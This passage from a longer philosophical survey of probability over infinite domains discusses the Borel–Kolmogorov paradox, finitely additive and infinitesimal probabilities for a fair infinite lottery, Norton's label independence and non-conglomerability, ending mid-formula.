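The ambiguity arises because the limiting premise has measure zero, where measure extends shares to infinite sets of truth assignments. X_n has a share of 1/2^(n−1) and Y_n has a share of 3/2^(n+1), and both approach 0. If a premise instead has a positive measure m, and a finite formula differs from it only on assignments with a total measure of e, then replacing the premise with the formula changes the numerator and the denominator of the ratio by at most e each. This has little effect when e is much smaller than m, so every series of formulas for which e approaches 0 leads to the same limit. When m is zero, no positive e is small compared with m. The set on which Y_n differs from X_n also has a measure that approaches 0, but it always makes up a quarter of X_n.

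Van Horn proves that suitable series of finite formulas exist for any measurable premise and query, as long as the premise has positive measure. The earlier premises "q or p1", "q or p2" and so on satisfy that condition, so every suitable series gives q a probability of 1. The theorem does not cover premises of measure zero, such as "s2, s3, s4 and all later symbols are true".

### The Borel–Kolmogorov paradox

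The same difficulty arises with continuous quantities, where mathematicians knew of it long before anyone applied it to truth assignments. The standard example is named after Kolmogorov and the French mathematician Émile Borel. Someone chooses a point on a sphere at random, so that regions of equal area are equally probable. You then learn that the point lies on a particular great circle, a circle that divides the sphere in half, like the equator. How probable is it that the point lies on a given arc of that circle?

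By symmetry, the answer should be proportional to the length of the arc. But a circle has no area, so the premise has probability zero and the ratio is 0/0. A natural approach is to replace the circle with a thin region around it and let the region shrink, but there is more than one way to do this.

Take half of a great circle, running from the north pole to the south pole, and ask for the probability that the point lies on the middle third of it, within 30 degrees of the equator. One thin region around this line is a wedge, like a segment of an orange, which contains all points whose longitude differs from that of the line by less than a small angle ε. On a sphere of radius 1, with ε in radians, the part of the wedge between latitudes a and b has an area of

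2ε × (sin b − sin a).

The whole wedge runs from −90 to 90 degrees, so its area is 4ε. The part between −30 and 30 degrees has an area of 2ε × (1/2 + 1/2) = 2ε. The ratio is 1/2 however thin the wedge becomes, because ε cancels.

We can also turn the coordinates so that the same line lies along half of a new equator. The line then spans 180 degrees of longitude, and its middle third covers 60 of them. This time the thin region is a band of points whose new latitude is less than ε from zero. The band is equally wide everywhere, so each degree of longitude contains the same area, and the middle third has probability 60/180 = 1/3. The wedge gives a higher probability because it is widest in the middle and narrows to nothing at the poles. Datta (2026) gives the corresponding probability densities, which are (cos φ)/2 at latitude φ along a meridian and a constant 1/(2π) around the equator.

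In *Paradoxes of Probability Theory* (1994), a draft chapter of his later book, Jaynes recalls seeing scientists and statisticians argue at professional meetings over which of these answers was correct. He thought neither side was right, because "great circle" is ambiguous until someone specifies the limiting operation that produces it. The chapter makes the same point about a line in a plane. The regions |y| < ε and |y| < ε|x| both shrink to the line y = 0 as ε goes to 0, but if the first gives a density g(x) along the line, the second gives one proportional to |x|g(x). More generally, a region whose width at x is proportional to f(x) gives a density proportional to f(x)g(x). Jaynes therefore allowed a premise of measure zero only as the explicit limit of premises with positive probability.

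Kolmogorov had reached a similar conclusion by a different argument. Suppose the probability were proportional to length on every meridian. Then the probability that the point was within 30 degrees of the equator would be 1/3, whichever meridian it lay on. But that zone covers half the sphere's surface, so its unconditional probability is 1/2. Kolmogorov inferred that a hypothesis of probability zero, considered in isolation, does not determine a conditional probability. One has to treat the circle as one member of a partition, such as the division of the sphere into meridians through two given poles. The conditional probabilities must then average out to the unconditional ones, which leads to the wedge answer of 1/2. But the averages don't fix the value on any one meridian, because changing the value on a single meridian, or on any set of meridians with total probability zero, alters no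 average.

Jaynes and Kolmogorov both consider the question incomplete. Jaynes completes it with a series of approximations, and Kolmogorov with a partition. Either addition is harmless for most uses of probability, but not for logical probability, which is meant to depend only on a premise and a query. One could try to put the extra information into the premise. If an instrument measures longitude to within a small error, the observer learns that the point lies in a wedge, and that premise has positive probability. An instrument that detects whether the point is close to the circle would justify the band. This works well for measurements, but it doesn't help with a hypothesis that someone wants to consider without having measured anything, such as that the point lies exactly on the circle.

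Gyenis, Hofer-Szabó and Rédei distinguish two reactions to the paradox. The conservative one, which they defend, resolves it within Kolmogorov's theory. The radical one, which includes Hájek's proposal, takes conditional probability as the basic notion. Hájek's proposal allows someone to choose the symmetrical value of 1/3 for every great circle, but this choice again conflicts with the area of the zone.

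### Giving every set a value

Mathematicians have ways to assign a value even where an ordinary limit doesn't exist. One of them uses an ultrafilter, a rule that classifies every set of whole numbers as "large" or "small". The set of all whole numbers is large and the empty set is small. Any set that includes a large set is large, and so is the intersection of two large sets. Exactly one of any set and its complement is large. A free ultrafilter also classifies every finite set as small, so changing any finite number of cases doesn't affect the value.

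We find the probability of a set A from its share of the first N numbers, for N = 1, 2, 3 and so on. These shares all lie between 0 and 1. We divide that interval in half and sort the values of N by which half the share falls in. This gives two complementary sets, so exactly one of them is large. We keep the half that goes with the large set, divide it again, and continue. The remaining intervals close in on a single number, which becomes the probability of A. If A has a natural density, its probability equals that density, because the shares converge to it. The probabilities are finitely additive, because for every N the shares of two non-overlapping sets add up to the share of their union. Each single ticket still has probability 0, so countable additivity still fails.

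In the first-digit example, the numbers that begin with 1 can have any probability from 1/9 to 5/9, depending on the choice of free ultrafilter. The probability is 1/9 if the set 9, 99, 999 and so on counts as large, and 5/9 if the set 19, 199, 1,999 and so on does. The values in between are possible because the share of numbers that begin with 1 changes in ever smaller steps as it swings back and forth, and so keeps passing arbitrarily close to every value between them. More generally, Kerkvliet and Meester note that if a set has no natural density, different finitely additive extensions of natural density give it different probabilities.

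A Banach limit gives every bounded sequence of numbers a value, which equals the ordinary limit where there is one. The value of a sum of two sequences is the sum of their values, a sequence without negative terms never gets a negative value, and dropping a sequence's first term doesn't change its value. These conditions allow only one value for some sequences that have no ordinary limit. For example, 1, 0, 1, 0, ... must have the value 1/2, because dropping its first term gives a sequence with the same value, and the two add up to 1, 1, 1, .... A Banach limit also gives a probability to any set of natural numbers, if the set is written as a sequence with 1 for each number in it and 0 for each number outside it. This probability stays the same if every member of the set moves up by one.

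For the sequence of premises X_2, Y_2, X_3, Y_3 and so on, the two methods give s1 different probabilities. An ultrafilter classifies either the X stages or the Y stages as large, so it gives s1 a probability of 1/2 or 2/3. A Banach limit gives the average of the two, 7/12. The limiting premise gives no reason to prefer any of these figures.

Nor is it clear what being "uniform" on the whole numbers should mean. *On the probability that two random integers are coprime* (2018) describes three requirements that would all be equivalent to equal probabilities in a suitable finite problem:

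- The probability equals the natural density wherever that exists. Kadane and O'Hagan proved in 1995 that a finitely additive probability on all sets can satisfy this.
- Moving every member of a set up by one doesn't change its probability.
- For every k, the k possible remainders after division by k are equally probable.

Each requirement implies the next, but the reverse does not hold. Consider the set that contains the numbers from 10 to 11, from 100 to 102, from 1,000 to 1,003 and so on. Its density is 0 because the gaps grow much faster than the runs. But the runs grow without bound, so some Banach limits concentrate on them and give the set probability 1. *Prime-Residue-Class of Uniform Charges on the Integers* (2018) starts from a still weaker condition, that each single number has probability 0 and all of them together have probability 1. With finite additivity, this condition determines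 the probabilities only of sets that are finite or have a finite complement.

Kerkvliet and Meester try to reduce the number of answers by strengthening the notion of uniformity. Their main condition concerns thinning a set by keeping only some of its members. Keeping every third even number, for instance, leaves the multiples of 6, whose probability is 1/2 × 1/3. They require this multiplication to hold whenever the set being thinned has a natural density and the pattern of thinning has a probability. They also require a set to be at least as probable as another if it has at least as many members up to every point. Together with a condition that changing a finite initial stretch of a set doesn't change its probability, these requirements fix the values of some sets that have no natural density. The values come from giving each number n a weight of 1/n instead of counting all numbers equally.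 For example, the weights between one power of 10 and the next add up to about ln 10, and the numbers that begin with 1 contribute about ln 2 of that, so their probability is ln 2 / ln 10, or about 0.301.

This is an improvement because it replaces a range of values with one. But Kerkvliet and Meester prove that, for sets outside a certain class, their conditions again allow different values. They see no reason why every set should have a probability. The conditions also refer to which numbers come earlier, so the value of 0.301 depends on the usual order of the numbers, as natural density does.

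No method can avoid that dependence completely. In a finite problem, renaming the symbols makes no difference to the counting rule. Suppose that renaming the infinitely many tickets never made a difference either. The even numbers, the odd numbers, the multiples of 4, and the even numbers that are not multiples of 4 are all infinite sets with infinite complements, so some renaming turns any of them into any other. They would therefore all have the same probability p. The last two sets together make up the even numbers, so p = 2p and p must be 0. The even and odd numbers would then have a total probability of 0, although one of these two sets must contain the winning ticket. A finitely additive probability that covers these sets must therefore treat some ways of naming the tickets differently from others, and the premise gives no grounds for doing so.

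There is also no explicit way to choose one of the extensions. Kerkvliet and Meester point out that, without the axiom of choice, one cannot prove from the usual axioms of set theory that a finitely additive probability exists that covers all sets of whole numbers and gives each number 0. The axiom of choice states that one can select a member from each of infinitely many sets even without a rule for selecting them, and the proof needs some version of it. Li (2025), in *Are nonmeasurable sets significant for epistemology?*, calls objects of this kind nonconstructive, and argues that people may leave a hypothesis without a probability if it depends on a set whose membership nobody could check. That doesn't excuse the gaps in natural density, because anyone can check whether a number begins with 1. Only the ultrafilter that would give the set of such numbers a probability is nonconstructive.

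On de Finetti's view, having many possible extensions is not a problem, because a probability is a person's degree of belief and different people may hold different coherent ones. In a theory of logical probability, however, the premise and the query are supposed to fix the answer, so a value that also depends on the choice of an ultrafilter isn't a logical probability in the original sense.

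## Can infinitely many alternatives be equally probable?

The tickets of an infinite lottery cannot all have the same probability if probabilities are real numbers and countable additivity holds. Suppose the tickets are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, exactly one will win, and nothing favours any of them. If each ticket has the same positive probability, finite additivity is enough to give some finite set of tickets a total probability above 1, which is impossible. At one in a million each, for example, the first two million tickets would have a total probability of 2. If each ticket has probability 0 instead, countable additivity gives the whole set a probability of 0, although one ticket is certain to win.

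Defenders of countable additivity conclude that the tickets cannot be equally probable. Others keep equal probabilities. Some of them give up only countable additivity, some give up finite additivity too, and some allow probabilities that are not real numbers.

### De Finetti's case for zero

De Finetti gave each ticket probability 0 and required only finite additivity. *Beyond finite additivity* (Howson, 2024) sets out the reasoning. Nobody objects to equal probabilities for finitely many alternatives, or to a uniform density over an interval, which contains uncountably many points. It would be odd if only countably infinite sets, which are between these in size, required a biased distribution.

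The bias would also be severe. Under countable additivity the tickets' probabilities must add up to 1, so some finite group of tickets has more than 99% of the probability and the infinitely many others share the rest. If the probabilities are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, the first seven tickets are enough. De Finetti thought it strange that a purely formal axiom should force such an opinion on someone who knows of no difference between the tickets.

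If each ticket has probability 0, so does any finite set of tickets. This has the odd consequence that, whatever number you name, you should be certain that the winning number will be higher. Howson sees no reason to regret excluding such a lottery, and defends a rule weaker than countable additivity that would exclude it. But the oddity may come from the lottery itself rather than from the zero probabilities. For any number you name, only finitely many tickets are lower and infinitely many are higher, so anyone who regards the tickets as equally probable will expect a higher one.

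### Betting on every ticket at once

A Dutch book is a set of bets that someone considers acceptable one by one, but that together guarantee a loss. De Finetti used Dutch books to justify the rules of probability, and he pointed out that his own lottery allows one. If you give a ticket probability 0, you should be willing to promise to pay a dollar if it wins, for nothing in return. An opponent who collects such a promise for every ticket is certain to take a dollar from you.

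De Finetti answered that the argument assumes a package of fair bets is fair. This isn't always true even of a few bets, because someone who dislikes risk may accept each of them separately and refuse them all together. He considered it a good enough approximation when the stakes are small and the bets are few, and the Dutch book arguments for finite additivity and the multiplication rule need at most three bets. In his view, extending the assumption to infinitely many bets begs the question. He therefore called a set of probabilities coherent if no finite set of bets guarantees a loss. The lottery's probabilities are coherent in this sense, since any finite number of promises leaves infinitely many tickets on which you would owe nothing.

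The philosopher Vann McGee strengthened this reply in 1999 with an infinite Dutch book against someone whose probabilities are countably additive. Lopez-Wild goes through the example in *Countable Dutch Book Arguments*. Someone tosses a fair coin repeatedly, and you may bet on when the first tail appears.

| Bet | You lose | You win | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | £1 if toss 1 is heads | £3 if the first tail is on toss 1 | £1 |
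| 2 | £4 if the first tail is on toss 1 | £12 if it is on toss 2 | £1 |
| 3 | £12 if the first tail is on toss 2 | £32 if it is on toss 3 | £1 |
| 4 | £32 if the first tail is on toss 3 | £80 if it is on toss 4 | £1 |

The series continues in the same way, and every bet in it is favourable. But if you accept them all, you lose £1 whatever happens. If toss 1 is tails, you win £3 and lose £4. If the first tail comes later, the win on one bet cancels the loss on the next, leaving the £1 you lost on the first bet. If no tail ever comes, that £1 is the only money that changes hands. If infinite Dutch books proved irrationality, it would be irrational to believe that a coin is fair.

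Lopez-Wild replies that McGee's stakes grow without limit, and that the argument for countable additivity needs only bets whose running totals stay within a fixed bound. The statistician David Freedman showed that under this restriction, a Dutch book exists against a set of probabilities if and only if they are not countably additive. The book against the infinite lottery meets the restriction because nobody ever owes more than a dollar.

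The restriction is reasonable, since no real bettor has unlimited money, but it doesn't remove de Finetti's objection. Lopez-Wild points out that in McGee's example the first n bets have an expected gain of £n, while the whole series has a value of −£1, so the value of the whole is not the limit of the values of its finite parts. The lottery book has the same defect under de Finetti's probabilities. The first n promises have an expected cost of 0, because the first n tickets have probability 0, but the whole set of promises costs a dollar. Anyone who insists that the value of the whole must equal the limit whenever the stakes are bounded is assuming countable additivity in another form.

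Arguments from accuracy don't settle the matter either. These arguments rely on a measure of how far someone's probabilities are from the truth, usually the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between each statement's probability and its truth value (1 for true, 0 for false). Kelley and Neth, in *Accuracy and Infinity*, consider someone who gives probability 0 to "the winning number is at most N" for every N. Whichever ticket wins, infinitely many of these statements are true, so the penalty is infinite. Someone who is certain for no reason that ticket 7 will win gets only a finite penalty. If ticket 10 wins, this person is wrong only about N = 7, 8 and 9, for a penalty of 3. The impartial probabilities are therefore less accurate than the arbitrary ones whichever ticket wins.

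Kelley and Neth find the same fault in a countably additive distribution, in which the probability that a number is at least N is 1/√(N + 1), so the problem is not unique to de Finetti's view. The fault also disappears if the person has probabilities only for the individual tickets. The penalty is then 1 whichever ticket wins, and no other set of probabilities gives a lower penalty in every case.

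### Could anyone calculate the probabilities?

Lopez-Wild (2026) proves in *Computable Bayesian Epistemology* that no computable probability measure on a countably generated algebra is merely finitely additive. An algebra is a collection of sets that includes the complement of each of its members and the union of any two. It is countably generated if one can build all its members from a countable list of them, which is true of nearly all the spaces statisticians use. A probability measure is computable if a program can approximate the probability of any set in the algebra to any desired precision.

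Most sets of whole numbers have no finite description, so the program has to receive a set as an endless list of clues, such as "5 belongs to it" or "nothing above 100 belongs to it". It reads the clues in order and, after finitely many of them, must print a first estimate, which it can't take back.

Suppose a program calculates the probabilities of sets of tickets in the infinite lottery. We give it the clues "1 belongs", "2 belongs", "3 belongs" and so on, which together describe the set of all the tickets. That set has probability 1, so after some number m of clues the program must print an estimate that differs from 1 by less than 1/2. But these m clues also fit the set of only the numbers 1 to m, which has probability 0. If the next clue is that nothing above m belongs to the set, the estimate is wrong. A program that waits for more clues has the same problem with a larger m.

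The general proof relies on the continuity of every computable function. If the sets A1, A2, A3 and so on grow and together make up A, then any finite amount of information about A also fits every set from some point on. A program that calculates probabilities must therefore give these sets values that approach the probability of A. Given finite additivity, this condition is equivalent to countable additivity.

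The form of the clues matters a great deal. Lopez-Wild bases it on the order topology, the usual way of defining closeness between sets ordered by inclusion, and allows any other code that a program can translate into the standard one and back. But people usually know a set by a description, such as "the even numbers". Sets that repeat with a fixed period from some point on, like the even numbers or all the numbers above 100, each have a finite description, and combining them with "and", "or" and "not" gives sets of the same kind. A short program can calculate their natural densities exactly by counting the members in one period, and these densities are only finitely additive. A reasoner with limited powers can therefore treat the tickets as equally probable over a large and useful collection of sets. This is consistent with the theorem because the program receives descriptions instead of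 clues.

Lopez-Wild uses the principle that "ought" implies "can" to argue that the beliefs of people, animals and computers must be countably additive if they are coherent, since none of them can do anything that a Turing machine, an idealized computer, cannot do. Huttegger, Walsh and Zaffora Blando (2025), in *Bayesian Convergence for Computably Bounded Agents*, also propose computable probability as a model of realistic reasoners. But de Finetti permitted, and did not require, violations of countable additivity. Even if nobody can use that permission, it doesn't follow that anyone has a duty to satisfy countable additivity. The argument has even less force for logical probability, because logical consequence is a relation between statements whether or not anyone can calculate it. In first-order logic, no program can decide for every premise and conclusion whether the conclusion follows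 from the premise.

### Norton's argument from relabelling

De Finetti treats every ticket alike by giving each probability zero, but the probabilities of infinite sets of tickets still depend on the numbering. The philosopher John Norton considers this a form of bias. In *The Material Theory of Induction* he proposes a test for impartiality called label independence, which requires that every truth that bears on the chances remain true however one rearranges the labels. A fair roulette wheel passes this test because it would still be fair if we rearranged the numbers on its pockets.

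In an infinite lottery, this test is incompatible even with finite additivity, as the earlier argument about renaming tickets showed. Norton's version starts with the even and odd tickets, which can exchange labels and must therefore have probability 1/2 each. Now relabel the tickets as follows:

| Old label | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New label | 1 | 4 | 2 | 8 | 3 | 12 | 5 | 16 |

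The tickets with even labels now carry the multiples of 4, and those with odd labels carry all the other numbers. The multiples of 4 must therefore have probability 1/2 as well. Similar rearrangements give 1/2 to the numbers that leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 4, to those that leave 2, and to those that leave 3. These four sets do not overlap and together contain every ticket, so their probabilities should add up to 1, but they add up to 2.

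Norton keeps label independence and gives up additivity, so the "chance" of a set depends only on how many tickets it contains and how many it leaves out. A set of n tickets has chance V_n, and we should not expect it to contain the winner. A set that leaves out only n tickets has chance V_−n, and we should expect it to contain the winner. Every set that contains infinitely many tickets and leaves out infinitely many has the same chance, V_∞, which Norton describes as "as likely as not". The powers of 10 are therefore as likely to include the winner as all the other numbers are.

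Chances can still behave like probabilities within a finite set. If the winner is one of ten known tickets, and the physical facts about the lottery support it, each of the ten has a probability of 1/10. Norton remarks that this reverses de Finetti's scheme, in which finite sets have probability 0 and additivity matters only for infinite ones.

Repeated draws give stranger results. Suppose ten independent lotteries each produce a number. There are infinitely many ways for all ten numbers to be the same, but only finitely many for all of them to be below a billion. If, as Norton assumes, an outcome that can happen in infinitely many ways is more likely than one that can happen in only finitely many, then ten identical numbers are more likely than ten numbers below a billion. The same holds for any finite limit.

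Other philosophers, including Paul Bartha, Sylvia Wenmackers and Leon Horsten, are unwilling to give up finite additivity. A betting example shows why. If V_∞ meant that 50 cents was a fair price for a chance to win a dollar, you would pay two dollars for four bets, one on each possible remainder when the winning number is divided by 4, and get one dollar back. This Dutch book needs only finitely many bets, so de Finetti's reply doesn't help. Norton can answer that V_∞ is not a betting rate, but then his theory offers someone choosing between a bet on the even numbers and a bet on the multiples of a million no guidance except that the two have the same chance.

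One can also question whether impartiality requires probabilities to stay the same under every rearrangement of the labels. A weaker test requires this only for rearrangements that move finitely many labels. The two tests are equivalent in a finite lottery, but in an infinite one many rearrangements move infinitely many labels. Natural density passes the weaker test because changing finitely many members of a set never affects its density. The finitely additive probabilities that extend natural density also pass.

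Norton responds that this replaces the original problem with a different one, because natural density depends on how the tickets are numbered. Two people who number the same tickets differently will each accuse the other of favouring some of them, and nothing about the lottery can settle the dispute.

Jaynes would refuse to say whether infinitely many alternatives can be equally probable until someone specified a limiting process. Norton objects that scientific problems do not always come with one. Some cosmological theories imply infinitely many "pocket universes", and cosmologists have struggled to define probabilities over them because they have no preferred order.

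*Chance and the Continuum Hypothesis* (2021) argues that a fair infinite lottery could not exist because physical chances are countably additive. It also notes that Norton has conceded a fatal flaw in a lottery machine he once proposed. Whether such a lottery is possible matters to Norton because he holds that physical facts determine which rules of inductive reasoning apply, but it matters less for logical probability, which only needs the premise of a fair lottery to be consistent.

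### Infinitesimal probabilities

The dilemma at the start assumed that probabilities are real numbers. If probabilities can be infinitesimal, every ticket can have the same positive probability without the probabilities of any finite number of tickets adding up to 1. De Finetti knew of this option and dismissed it as "a useless complication of language". Benci, Horsten and Wenmackers (2011) worked it out in detail in *Non-Archimedean Probability*.

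Their values can be hyperreal numbers, which include the real numbers along with infinitesimal and infinite ones. We can construct a hyperreal number from an infinite sequence of real numbers. We add and multiply sequences term by term, and compare them using a free ultrafilter, which determines which sets of positions count as "large". Two sequences stand for the same number if they agree at a large set of positions, and one number is greater than another if its terms are greater at a large set. The sequence 1, 1/2, 1/3, ... stands for a positive infinitesimal, since its terms are all positive but eventually smaller than any given positive real number.

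Where natural density takes the limit of a set's shares of the first n tickets, Benci and colleagues take the hyperreal number that the whole sequence of shares stands for. Let α be the infinite number given by 1, 2, 3, .... This is the "number" of tickets, and every other set A has a number of members n(A), found by counting how many of its members are among the first n tickets. The probabilities are then

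P(A) = n(A)/α and P(A | B) = n(A and B)/n(B).

The second formula is the counting rule, with hyperreal numbers in place of ordinary counts. It works for every non-empty B, so it never produces 0/0. If you learn that the winner is either 4 or 9, each has probability 1/2, because (1/α)/(2/α) = 1/2. The table compares these values with natural density and Norton's chances.

| Set | Natural density | Infinitesimal theory | Norton's chance |
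|---|---|---|---|
| Ticket 7 | 0 | 1/α | V_1 |
| Tickets 7 and 8 | 0 | 2/α | V_2 |
| The perfect squares | 0 | About 1/√α | V_∞ |
| The even numbers | 1/2 | 1/2 or 1/2 − 1/(2α) | V_∞ |
| All tickets except 7 | 1 | 1 − 1/α | V_−1 |

The infinitesimal theory restores many properties of the finite theory. Every set of tickets has a probability, finite additivity holds, and only the empty set has probability 0. A set always has a smaller probability than any larger set that includes it, which is the strict order that Van Horn required. Countable additivity in the usual sense does not hold, because the first n tickets have a total probability of n/α, which is infinitesimal for every finite n. But the theory defines infinite sums differently, and under its definition α tickets with probability 1/α each have a total probability of 1.

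This approach is closely connected with de Finetti's, because rounding each probability to the nearest real number gives a finitely additive probability on all sets that agrees with natural density wherever the density exists. It is also connected with the proposal to take conditional probability as basic. A Popper function gives conditional probabilities directly, as real numbers, even when the condition has probability 0. Brickhill and Horsten (2016), in *Popper Functions, Lexicographical Probability, and Non-Archimedean Probability*, prove that every probability function of Benci and colleagues' kind is infinitesimally close to some Popper function, and vice versa. We can therefore have sensible conditional probabilities without infinitesimals, but the unconditional probability of each ticket is then 0 again.

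### Which infinitesimal?

The even numbers have two possible values in the table because the ultrafilter decides whether α is even or odd. If the even positions are large, exactly half the tickets are even and the probability is 1/2. If the odd positions are large, there is one more odd ticket than even tickets. Benci and colleagues show that one can avoid this ambiguity by counting only at suitable stages. If we count the first 1, 2, 6, 24, 120 tickets and so on through the factorials, the multiples of k have a probability of exactly 1/k for every k. This convention is sensible, but it is not part of the premise.

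The choice of ultrafilter can change a probability by more than an infinitesimal. *Indeterminacy of fair infinite lotteries* criticizes Wenmackers and Horsten for illustrating this effect with the odd and even numbers, where it is tiny. For the numbers whose first digit is 1, the choice matters as much as it did when probabilities were real numbers. The order of the tickets also still matters.

Pruss (2018) raises a more general objection in *Underdetermination of infinitesimal probabilities*, arguing that there is no reason to choose one infinitesimal over another. Every probability can be split into the nearest real number and an infinitesimal remainder. Doubling all the remainders raises each ticket's probability to 2/α. The new values are still positive and finitely additive, the set of all tickets still has probability 1, and any two sets compare as they did before. Bottazzi and Katz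 (2020) report in *Infinite lotteries, spinners, and the applicability of hyperreals* that Pruss proves every hyperreal probability has uncountably many rivals that lead to the same preferences between actions.

Bottazzi and Katz reply that these rivals violate a basic rule of hyperreal mathematics. Its transfer principle extends the ordinary laws of finite sets and real numbers to their hyperreal counterparts, but only to "internal" objects, which are roughly those that can be built from sequences of ordinary ones. Rounding to the nearest real number is not internal, so a probability function that depends on it is not internal either. For example, if each of α tickets has the doubled probability 2/α, the transferred rule of addition gives a total of 2 instead of 1. *Internality, transfer, and infinitesimal modeling of infinite processes* (2020), the sequel to their article, argues that the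 infinitesimal is no longer underdetermined once we allow only internal functions.

This answers Pruss's rivals, but only after someone has chosen α. An older complaint was that nobody could specify a particular system of hyperreal numbers, but Pruss concedes that Vladimir Kanovei and Saharon Shelah have explicitly defined one. Defining the system still doesn't determine which of its infinite numbers is the number of tickets. Choosing that number is an ordinary modelling choice in a mathematical model, but it is an additional input in a theory of logical probability.

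### Shifting a sequence of coin tosses

The philosopher Timothy Williamson argued in 2007 that infinitesimals fail even for fair coins. Suppose somebody tosses a fair coin once a second for ever, and let x be the probability that every toss lands heads. The first toss has probability 1/2 of landing heads and is independent of the rest, so x is half the probability that all the later tosses land heads. But the later tosses are also an endless series of fair tosses at one-second intervals. If their probability of all landing heads is also x, then x = x/2, so x must be 0 and cannot be a positive infinitesimal.

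Ruth Weintraub replied that the argument depends on relabelling the tosses, which infinitesimal probabilities do not allow. Bottazzi and Katz develop this reply with a model in which the number of tosses is an infinite hyperreal whole number K. The probability that every toss lands heads is then 1/2^K, and the probability that every toss after the first lands heads is 1/2^(K−1), because that series is one toss shorter. They point out that nobody can toss a coin infinitely often, so any mathematical description is an idealization. Williamson builds his conclusion into the model by using the ordinary whole numbers, in which removing the first term leaves a series of the same kind.

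A logical theory has to apply to the premise it is given, and a language with symbols s1, s2, s3 and so on is a clear case, even though no physical fact forces us to use the ordinary whole numbers. We can also state the objection without relabelling anything. Suppose a second fair coin starts one second after the first, so that its tosses coincide with the first coin's second, third and later tosses. The two coins differ only in their starting times. A defender of infinitesimals must either say that the second coin is more likely to land heads for ever merely because it started later, or deny that its tosses are as likely to be all heads as the first coin's tosses at the same times.

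Parker, in *More Trouble for Regular Probabilities*, extends the objection to movements in space. The example is an infinite sequence of points on the rim of a spinner, each one radian further round than the last. No two points coincide, because one radian is not a rational fraction of a full turn. Rotating the whole set by one radian moves each point to the position of the next, so the rotated set is the original without its first point. If every possible outcome has a positive probability, the rotated set must be less probable than the original, even though the spinner is perfectly symmetrical. Parker concludes that physical laws that are the same at every place and time cannot determine chances of this kind.

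For logical probability, the coin example reveals a conflict that doesn't depend on which numbers we use. The statement "every symbol from s1 onwards is true" implies "every symbol from s2 onwards is true", but not the reverse, so a strict order makes the first statement less probable. But if we rename s2 as s1, s3 as s2 and so on, the second statement becomes the first, and in a finite problem renaming never changes a probability. The conflict can't arise in a finite problem because renaming can't turn a finite formula into a strictly stronger one. A theory that covers both infinitely long statements has to give up either the strict order or the freedom to rename infinitely many symbols at once. Real-valued probabilities with equal weights give both statements probability 0, which loses the strict order. Infinitesimals preserve the order, but they make a statement's probability depend on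 how the symbols are named.

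## What is non-conglomerability, and how serious is it?

A probability P is conglomerable in a partition if, whenever P(A | C) is between a and b for every cell C, P(A) is between a and b as well. For example, if rain tomorrow is at least 60% probable whichever way the wind blows, it should be at least 60% probable to someone who doesn't know which way the wind will blow. Every probability meets this condition in a finite partition. Probabilities that are finitely but not countably additive, such as de Finetti's for the infinite lottery, can violate it in an infinite partition.

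### Why finite partitions cause no trouble

Let C1, C2, ..., Cn be the cells of a finite partition. They divide A into n mutually exclusive pieces, so finite additivity and the product rule give

P(A) = P(A | C1)P(C1) + P(A | C2)P(C2) + ... + P(A | Cn)P(Cn).

The cells' probabilities add up to 1, so P(A) is a weighted average of the conditional probabilities. If no conditional probability exceeds b, then P(A) is at most b × (P(C1) + ... + P(Cn)) = b, and the lower limit follows in the same way. Jaynes remarks in *Paradoxes of Probability Theory* that the property may seem too trivial to deserve a name.

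The proof adds up the probabilities of the pieces of A, and it adds up the weights. If the partition is countably infinite, both steps need countable additivity. Without it, the probabilities of the pieces can add up to less than P(A) and the weights to less than 1, so P(A) need not be an average of the conditional probabilities. Dubins (1975), in *Finitely Additive Conditional Probabilities, Conglomerability and Disintegrations*, proved that a probability is such an average exactly when conglomerability holds for the expected values of random quantities, not only for the probabilities of events.

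### Dubins's example

The mathematician Lester Dubins also devised the standard example of a violation. A screen is about to display a whole number from 0 upwards, and there are two hypotheses about the machine behind it:

- A: the machine runs de Finetti's infinite lottery, so each number has probability 0.
- B: the machine tosses a fair coin until it lands tails and displays the number of heads, so the number n has probability 1/2^(n+1).

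Each hypothesis has a prior probability of 1/2. The probability that the screen displays n is therefore

P(n) = P(n | A)P(A) + P(n | B)P(B) = 0 + 1/2^(n+1) × 1/2 = 1/2^(n+2).

This is positive, so we can use Bayes' rule without dividing by zero:

P(A | n) = P(n | A)P(A)/P(n) = 0, and so P(B | n) = 1.

The calculation is the same for every n. You start out undecided between A and B, but you know that you will be certain of B whatever number you see. The averaging argument fails because the values of P(n), which are 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on, add up to only 1/2. The missing half belongs to A, which has probability 1/2 although each of its pieces "A and n" has probability 0.

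### The rectangular array

In another example, two partitions give opposite answers about how probable a single event is. Someone chooses a pair of positive whole numbers, i and j, and the event is that i is less than j. Each pair has probability 0, even given any infinite set of pairs.

If you learn that i is 5, the statement that j is greater than i is false only for values of j from 1 to 5. A finite set of pairs has probability 0, so the statement has probability 1, as it would for any other value of i. If you learn instead that j is 5, the statement is true only for values of i from 1 to 4, so it has probability 0, as it would for any other value of j. Conglomerability over the values of i therefore requires the unconditional probability to be 1, while conglomerability over the values of j requires it to be 0, so conglomerability must fail for at least one of them. If two people each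 draw a number in this way, each will be certain, after looking at their own, that the other person's is higher.

Nothing of the kind happens in a finite array, where i runs from 1 to M, j runs from 1 to N, and all MN pairs are equally probable. Given a value of i up to N, there are N − i larger values of j, so the conditional probability is (N − i)/N. With i fixed, this approaches 1 as N grows. Given a value of j up to M, there are j − 1 smaller values of i, so the conditional probability is (j − 1)/M, which approaches 0 as M grows. Counting all the pairs with i less than j gives

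P(i < j) = (2N − M − 1)/(2N) if M ≤ N, and (N − 1)/(2M) if M ≥ N.

Let r = M/N. If M and N grow while r stays the same, the unconditional probability approaches 1 − r/2 when r is at most 1, and 1/(2r) otherwise.

| r = M/N | Limit given any fixed i | Limit given any fixed j | Unconditional limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | 1 | 0 | 0.95 |
| 1/2 | 1 | 0 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 |
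| 10 | 1 | 0 | 0.05 |

The conditional limits are the same in every row, so they contain no information about r, but the unconditional limit depends on nothing else.

### How large a violation can be

Violations are not confined to a few contrived examples. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (1984), in *The Extent of Non-Conglomerability of Finitely Additive Probabilities*, start from a theorem of Kōsaku Yosida and Edwin Hewitt, by which every finitely additive probability P splits into two parts:

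P = αP_c + βP_d, with α + β = 1.

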